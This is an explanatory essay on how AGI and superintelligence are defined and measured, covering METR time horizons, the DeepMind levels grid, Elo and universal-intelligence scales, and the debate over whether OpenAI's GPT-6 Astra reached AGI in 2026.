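METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. They differ a lot even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's task set.

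Everyday research seems to be much harder for AI than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate in October 2026 at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, the 50% horizon would be a little over two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He is right that a horizon from METR's tasks can't be assumed to apply elsewhere. OpenAI's figures are less useful for measuring growth, because its staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

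METR has since tried to cover more of this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

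### AGI for a second, a day or a year

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term t-AGI for a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets only time t. The system itself has no time limit.

- A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text or justify an opinion.
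- A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, diagnose patients and learn the rules of new games.
- A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and review scientific papers.
- A one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries.
- A one-year AGI would have to be better at almost everything, since people can usually divide longer projects into parts.

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also extended the idea to groups, and thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

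A system with a one-hour time horizon is not necessarily a one-hour AGI, because METR's measure requires success on half of a set of mostly software tasks, while Ngo's requires beating most experts on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's definition is much closer to what people mean by AGI but much harder to test, because testers must decide how many tasks count as "most", as they must with the DeepMind grid.

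Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. But many workers could share most of the reading, while the inventor has to develop an understanding of the device that nobody had before. METR avoids part of this problem by leaving out tasks that are easy to split up. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Task time also leaves out the time spent gaining expertise. A chess grandmaster can choose a strong move in one second, but only because of years of practice.

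### Choosing the mark

Many points on Ngo's scale or METR's horizon could mark AGI, and someone still has to choose one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's horizon to predict when AI will reach a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

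The forecasters had to decide how long a horizon such a system would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower estimate put every system closer to the required horizon without changing any system's measured horizon.

How much closer depends on how one measures the distance. The table uses an invented system with an 80% horizon of two hours and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. The last two columns show how long the horizon would take to reach each mark if it doubled every 4 months (Kokotajlo's new estimate) or every 5.5 months (his old one).

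| Required 80% horizon | Multiple of two hours | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 83 | 6.4 | 26 months | 35 months |
| One year | 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 months | 55 months |
| Three years | 3,000 | 11.6 | 46 months | 64 months |

Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes two thirds of the distance in hours but only 1.6 of the 11.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. The change in the doubling time matters more, because it shortens the wait for a one-year horizon by 15 months.

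The lower requirement was probably not the main reason the forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, although the update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo. The change would have mattered far more if Kokotajlo had set the requirement at one month instead of one year.

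Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the required horizon is understandable. If a model with a short measured horizon can already do large programming projects, an automated coder may not need a horizon of three years. But this is a judgment about what programming requires, and METR's chart can't confirm it, because the chart would look the same whether the required horizon were a month or a decade.

The mark is also for programming, not for AGI. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for AGI, which it defines as a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is far stricter than Level 2 on the DeepMind grid. Someone who prefers the Level 2 definition would need a different mark, and probably a test with many more kinds of tasks.

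Giving people the same benchmarks would not reliably place them on the ECI scale, because their strengths differ from those of AI. An ordinary adult might do very well on simple visual puzzles that many models fail, but get nothing right on a test of research mathematics. The formula would have to represent both results with a single ability value, which would fit neither.

Another option is to convert a horizon into ECI-style units. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability predicts its 50% horizon fairly well:

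horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. A 50% horizon of one working year corresponds to an ability of about 4.4, and one of three years to about 4.7. GPT-5, at 2.65, would be 1.8 units below the first level and 2.1 below the second. These distances are uncertain because the formula comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most, and nobody has checked whether it still works for tasks that take a year.

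## What the top levels mean

Most definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) describe it as better than people at nearly everything, but they differ on whether the comparison is with the best individual, a large company or an entire field of research. A system could easily outperform the best individual but not an entire field.

### Better than any person

Level 5 on the DeepMind grid requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues write that an artificial superintelligence would do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it has to beat the best individual at each one.

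Level 5 requires a system to beat every specialist at their own specialty, which is much harder than being the best overall. The winner of an Olympic decathlon has the best combined score over ten events, but would probably lose each event to a specialist. Likewise, a system with better all-round results than anyone alive would not be at Level 5 if it still lost to the best chemist at chemistry or the best translator at translation.

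No system can outperform everyone at every task, because people already do some tasks perfectly. Anyone who knows the right replies at tic-tac-toe can force a draw, and an ASI could do no better. There are also tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and they count any such skill as outperforming all humans. These skills may be very useful, but they are weak evidence of superintelligence, because even a Geiger counter outperforms all humans at detecting radiation.

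Testing for Level 5 would also be difficult. Suppose a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample of a profession. The testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the profession would beat it. If the profession has a million members, up to about 3,000 could still be better. The testers would therefore have to find the best people and test them directly. This is easy in chess, which has world rankings, but there are no such rankings for middle managers.

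### Better than a whole field

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI. It must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this on virtually all tasks that matter to people, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, this means outperforming 300,000 person-years of expert work within one year. AlphaFold is not an ASI by this definition, however good it is, because it does only one task.

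The imaginary experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010, which keeps the standard fixed. People with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case a group could build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could beat people at anything. Genewein and colleagues think ten years would not be enough for a group starting from 2010 technology to build an ASI.

They also consider defining an ASI as a system that does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They think this could be an even higher bar, since people might be able to add something to a very powerful system for a long time. They prefer the first definition, partly because the second suggests that people would no longer be needed, even though someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

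A group is not always better than its best member. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by letting the group rely on its best individual whenever that works better, so an ASI in their sense has to beat individuals as well as groups.

The speed requirement is harder to defend. If a study has to follow patients for ten years to find out whether a diet prevents heart disease, it takes ten years no matter who runs it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the constraints that would limit any ASI, which also include the speed of light, imprecise measurements and problems that need too much computation. "Virtually all tasks" must therefore leave out a lot of slow experimental science, unless the ASI can find a good substitute for the experiment.

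OpenAI's leaders have used a less demanding standard. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. But a large corporation produces so much mainly because many people do ordinary tasks at the same time. Walmart has about two million employees. Many copies of a system slightly better than an expert could match that output without solving any problem that defeats a whole field of research, so they would meet the 2023 description but not the 2026 one. OpenAI's "Organizations" level has the same weakness.

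### Speed, numbers and quality

A system can exceed human ability in different ways, and Nick Bostrom distinguished three of them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing mind or organization in many general fields.
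- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

With enough computers, a company that had AGI could run many copies of it at high speed without improving the AGI itself. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that such a group would not be ASI, even though no single copy would exceed human level.

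This argument is strong for work that people can divide up or that mainly takes time, such as checking every building in a country against the fire code. It is weaker for problems that need a better idea. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight, and it probably wouldn't. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median person, and a million people with median ability in mathematics would not necessarily prove what one great mathematician can, though copies of an expert-level system would have a better chance.

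Copies may also be too similar to one another. Human organizations benefit from dividing the work and from having specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues think it is an open question whether copies of a single model, perhaps with different instructions, can get the benefit of specialist knowledge.

According to *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), even AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Testers would then have to decide whether to assign a level to the model or to the society. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies, so the same software could be an AGI when one copy is running and an ASI when ten million are.

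This makes the level depend partly on the budget. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a collective that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Far more people could then afford an ASI, although no copy in it would be any smarter.

### Ten thousand times smarter

In June 2024, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders that AGI would be one to ten times as intelligent as humans. He said that ASI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as humans and could arrive within ten years.

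A multiple makes sense only on a ratio scale, and no accepted measure of intelligence is one. An IQ of 100 is the average, and test designers set 15 points equal to one standard deviation. Ten thousand times the average would be an IQ of one million, which is meaningless. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people should be about 195. IQ therefore can't describe anything far above the best human, let alone something 10,000 times as intelligent as the average one.

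Son's multiple could refer to something that does have a unit:

- Speed. A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do a working year of 2,000 hours in 12 minutes.
- Numbers. Ten thousand copies of a human-level system would be equivalent to the staff of a fairly large company.
- Computation. A system could use 10,000 times as much computing power as an earlier one.

These are all measurable, but they don't measure intelligence, since the dog would still have a dog's mind if it thought 10,000 times faster. The effect of more computation is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about four years, but they don't know whether capability would grow in proportion or only by a small, steady amount each year. Son's figures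 place ASI far above AGI, which was already widely agreed, but their exact size has no clear meaning.

### Why percentiles run out

Once a system outperforms every human, its percentile can't go any higher, so all superhuman systems are rated Level 5, however much they differ. A scale based on percentiles of human runners would likewise rate a moped and a jet equally, because both are faster than every runner.

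Level 5, the highest on the DeepMind grid, includes chess programs of different strengths. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at this level, but in a 1,000-game match against a 2016 version of Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then, but the grid has no higher level for it.

The definition by Genewein and colleagues raises the top threshold but still doesn't distinguish between systems above it. Two systems that each outperform 30,000 experts are both ASIs, even if one is far better. Richard Ngo's comparison with all eight billion people working together for a year sets about the highest threshold that a comparison with people can.

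Chess has a scale that doesn't run out. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system based on the results of games between players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 700 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)), which is about 1/1.018, or 0.98. Over 100 games, this could mean 96 wins and 4 draws.

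| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 700 | 0.98 |

After each game, players who beat their expected score gain points and those who fall short lose them. The players don't have to be human, so the ratings of chess programs can keep rising as they play each other.

Suppose chess program A is rated 200 points above the best human and program B is rated 900 points above. Both would be at Level 5 because they are better than every human, but the gap between them is much larger than the gap between A and the human champion. B is 700 points above A and would score about 98% against it, while A would score only about 76% against the champion. A gap of 700 points also separates Magnus Carlsen, at his record human rating of 2882, from a strong club player.

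As on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only the differences between Elo ratings matter. The ratings of people and programs are comparable only if the two groups have played each other, directly or through shared opponents. Chess ratings may have a ceiling. Two nearly perfect programs will draw most of their games, and even a perfect program couldn't rate far above a nearly perfect one.

This system would be difficult to extend to everything an ASI might do. A chess game has a clear result, but a contest between two economic policies or two novels needs a judge. If both contestants are much more capable than any person, human judges may be unable to tell which is better. Even with good judges, each task would have a separate rating, and someone would still have to decide how much chess should count compared with medicine.

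### A scale with an endpoint

In 2007, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a measure called universal intelligence, which includes every possible task and uses a formula to decide how much each one counts. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
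- μ is an environment, meaning a world together with a rule for giving rewards. It could be a maze, a game of chess or a simulated economy.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. There are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. This is its Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how simple something is to describe.
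- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count for most of the score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1.

Hutter also defined AIXI, an imaginary agent with the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as a possible description of its world, with simpler ones more likely. It updates these probabilities with each observation and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward in the long run. A program built for chess could beat AIXI at chess, but no agent has a higher average over all environments. Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and treat it as the end of the scale, above any ASI that anyone could build.

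AIXI is a way of learning, so they compare it with the design and training method of a language model, not with a finished model like GPT-5. For a fair comparison with a finished model, AIXI would first need all the data the model was trained on.

Nobody can calculate the score, for humans or for machines. One reason is that K(μ) is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop, so you can't always know whether a shorter program exists. AIXI is impossible to run for similar reasons. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computation, but the most direct versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains.

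The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. A chess game might need a short program in a language with built-in commands for boards and pieces, but a much longer one in a language designed for music.

A simplified example with two environments shows the effect. Agent X earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B, and agent Y does the reverse. If the shortest programs are 3 bits for A and 5 bits for B, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so X scores 0.116 and Y scores 0.041. With another reference machine, A might need 5 bits and B 3, which would swap the scores and make Y the more intelligent agent by this measure.

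The choice of machine matters because program length is in the exponent of each environment's weight. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the shortest programs for an environment on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians often ignore that difference, but a translation program of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and they concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

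Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be relevant to our own. The average could include only tasks of current or future interest to people, but this would need extra assumptions, and AIXI could lose many of its guarantees. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, which is the same problem the DeepMind grid has. They therefore use the formula to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending well beyond humans, not to measure anything. This is reasonable, but the formula can't show how far along the continuum a system is.

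### Between AGI and ASI

Genewein's (2026) essay in *What comes after AGI?* also discusses this continuum. A Romanian news report on the essay, Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, summarizes the view that AI is not heading for a single threshold and could move gradually from AGI to ASI.

The DeepMind grid has two levels, Expert and Exceptional, between Competent AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues don't subdivide this region, but they suggest that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks would already be a kind of superintelligence. No person is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer, structural engineer and Finnish translator all at once. A system that was all of these would be better overall than any human because of its range, even if it was worse than the best surgeon at surgery. It would still be at Level 3 (Expert) on the grid.

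Their starting point is also slightly lower than it appears, because they equate AGI with Competent AGI but define it by the median person, while Morris and colleagues use the median among people who have the relevant skill.

Even the first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks, because AI abilities improve at different rates. A system becomes an AGI only when it is good enough at most tasks, so its faster-improving abilities keep getting better while the slower ones catch up. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score but none for storing long-term memories. If developers give a later model the memory of an ordinary adult, they have no reason to reduce its mathematical ability to the same level.

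AGI would also have the usual advantages of computer programs. Current language models can read several books in seconds, and anyone with a model's files and enough hardware can copy it. An AGI might plan a project no better than the median person, but it could read every relevant document first. If one AGI learned a company's accounting system, its owner could make a thousand copies of it instead of training each new worker separately.

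A machine that is exactly at human level in everything will therefore probably never exist. But a system with many superhuman abilities isn't necessarily close to ASI, which has to be superhuman at virtually everything and so will also be delayed by the abilities that improve most slowly. A system could surpass every mathematician and programmer and still be an average negotiator, teacher and manager.

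## Where the systems of 2026 are placed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had both said that AGI was here. Neither placed Astra on a scale, but the argument that followed brought together much of the evidence needed to place it.

### The claims and the first replies

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying "I think we're there," although he left readers to decide for themselves.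 This was his personal opinion, and Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year Brockman had described himself as "70 to 80% there". It isn't clear what the percentage refers to. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and admitted that he and his colleagues had once expected a moment everyone would recognize.

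Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6 and credited OpenAI's Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called the same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and he was announcing another 400,000.

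This was his second such announcement of the year. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, but his standard was an AI agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is short-lived. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying even earlier, in late 2025, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs".

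Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were. His complaint about definitions is fair, because Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" could be true or false depending on which standard he meant. Astra counts as AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, which chatbots met in 2023, but it clearly fails Marcus's own old test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

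### The AGI Society's list of tests

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, tried to supply the missing standards. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on September 10, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. They include:

- Turing's imitation game, better known as the Turing test.
- The Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't account for through its design.
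- The coffee test, attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid to do.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test of José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which measures how well an agent adapts to environments that a program generates.

The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that Astra had not been tested directly on several of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

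The tests on the list measure such different things that counting passes and failures would not be informative. The coffee test needs a robot body, which the DeepMind grid deliberately leaves out. The employment test is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so it would have been a natural choice for Brockman. It is also one of the hardest to carry out, because someone would have to try Astra in a representative sample of jobs.

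### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

The Society also included a list of tasks from a bet. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and wrote that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

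1. Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot twists and the characters' motives.
2. Answer similar questions about a new novel, including what it only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
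5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries on the same terms.
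10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two require expert ability and four push the limits of the most proficient people. The list seems to follow that order. A system that could do only the ordinary and expert tasks would score six out of ten, so it would need two of the last four to reach the passing score of eight. Translating proofs may be the easiest of these, though a pass requires success on all 20 papers. Even if the system managed that, it would still have to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery.

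This is much harder than Level 2 on the DeepMind grid. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and it is right about the last few. A pass would be excellent evidence of AGI, but a failure would be weak evidence against it unless it included some of the first six tasks. If Astra couldn't follow an ordinary film, for example, that would count against calling it AGI on almost any definition.

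On September 3, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that by September 6 Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two. Both estimates are his own, and he has money on the outcome. A panel of judges decides the bet, and they can take months and consult anyone they like.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness problem

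Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

To compare AI with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, the baseline is slightly harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. An AI's score depends on whether it completes the level and how few actions it needs.

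ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, Astra, run with two different harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory).

A model plays a game through a series of separate requests. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes it writes carry over to the next request, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

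| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on the lowest setting, compared with 62.7% on the highest setting with the Standard harness. Retaining its earlier work evidently helped much more than additional reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

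Both scores are correct, but people have misused them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got that score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

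The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models with each other. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare models with people, since the 500 volunteers could remember their earlier moves. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, had already accepted part of this argument during a dispute in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowed general settings open to every customer. The adapter seems to qualify, because it uses documented features that any developer can call.

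ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This is debatable, because most people would also do worse if they kept losing their train of thought. Still, the 99.9% is a score for Astra together with its memory features, since the model did not reach it without them.

The harness can make an even bigger difference. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If an older model from another company can do that with the right harness, finishing the benchmark no longer separates the strongest systems from the rest.

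With the adapter on its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim is limited to the benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and wrote of Astra, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but not many other parts of AGI.

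### Crediting one system with the work of several

A few days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The announcement adds little to the case that Astra is an AGI because, as the AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model produced the proof, by OpenAI's account, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof also still needed independent scrutiny.

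A level applies to a single system. Suppose three models each match skilled adults on a different third of all cognitive tasks. Together they cover every task, but none is at Level 2, because none matches skilled adults on most tasks. A company could combine them in one product that sends each request to the right model. That product might well be at Level 2, but someone would have to build and test it first, and it could fail at jobs that need all three kinds of ability at once.

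The Marcus–Brundage bet has a similar difficulty. Its terms forbid using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring for each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. The side betting on AI could therefore win even if no single model can do eight of the tasks as sold.

Results from older models don't always carry over to newer ones. The research firm Artificial Analysis tested Astra and found it worse than its predecessor at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts, The Next Web reports. The AGI Society's table implies that Astra can hold a conversation at least as well as earlier GPT models, which is probably true, but the same assumption could easily be wrong for more specialized skills.

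### Has any system reached Level 2?

A system has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks to reach Level 2 on the DeepMind grid. Morris and colleagues have not revised their 2023 placement, so the case that current systems have reached Level 2 has to rest on other people's tests.

Performance is a bigger obstacle for current systems than generality. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He thinks this is true of language models but not of people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. If he is right, language models belong in the grid's general column, but their level still depends on how well they do the tasks.

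**Computer use and office work.** The AGI Society lists several results that OpenAI reported for Astra:

- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a system has to complete tasks on a computer.
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which it works by typing commands.
- 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two other tests of AI agents.
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with the use of tools.
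- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems.

The Society gives no human scores for these benchmarks, so the percentages can't be converted to percentiles. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be comfortably above the median if skilled office workers averaged 30%, but far below it if they averaged 90%. People completed about 72% of the tasks on the original OSWorld, but that doesn't put Astra level with them, because version 2.0 is a different test. Hardly any skilled adults could do FrontierMath at all, so the 97.6% is strong evidence about one kind of task.

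OpenAI measured most of these results itself, and some of its figures changed after publication. Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch page and found five altered numbers, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's documentation didn't include the number of questions in the test of made-up answers. The changes are too small to affect a placement, but an outsider can't verify a result without knowing what was in the test.

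The outside results are less impressive. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Astra scored 61, no better than the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's own test of factual knowledge, its rate of made-up answers fell from 92% to 51%, a big improvement from a very poor starting point. Its rating for long office tasks rose by about 80 Elo points, which by the chess formula gives it an expected score of 61% against the older model, but its rating on another set of economically important tasks fell by about the same amount. None of these results compares Astra with people, but they show that a case for calling Astra an AGI would apply at least as well to some of its competitors.

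OpenAI's demonstrations are also weak evidence. Axios describes Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, and OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return from a wage statement. A skilled adult does such tasks correctly nearly every time, but a demonstration shows only that a system can succeed once.

The best evidence against Level 2 in open-ended research is that OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, and that METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful. A median researcher would presumably do better at both, but nobody has reported giving people the same tasks under the same conditions.

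**Learning new tasks.** The evidence favors Level 2. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person, and the general public is a reasonable comparison because nobody could have practiced the games. But as Forrester notes, Astra lost what it had learned when the run ended. A bookkeeper who mastered a new accounting program in an afternoon but forgot it by the next morning would not keep the job for long without very good notes.

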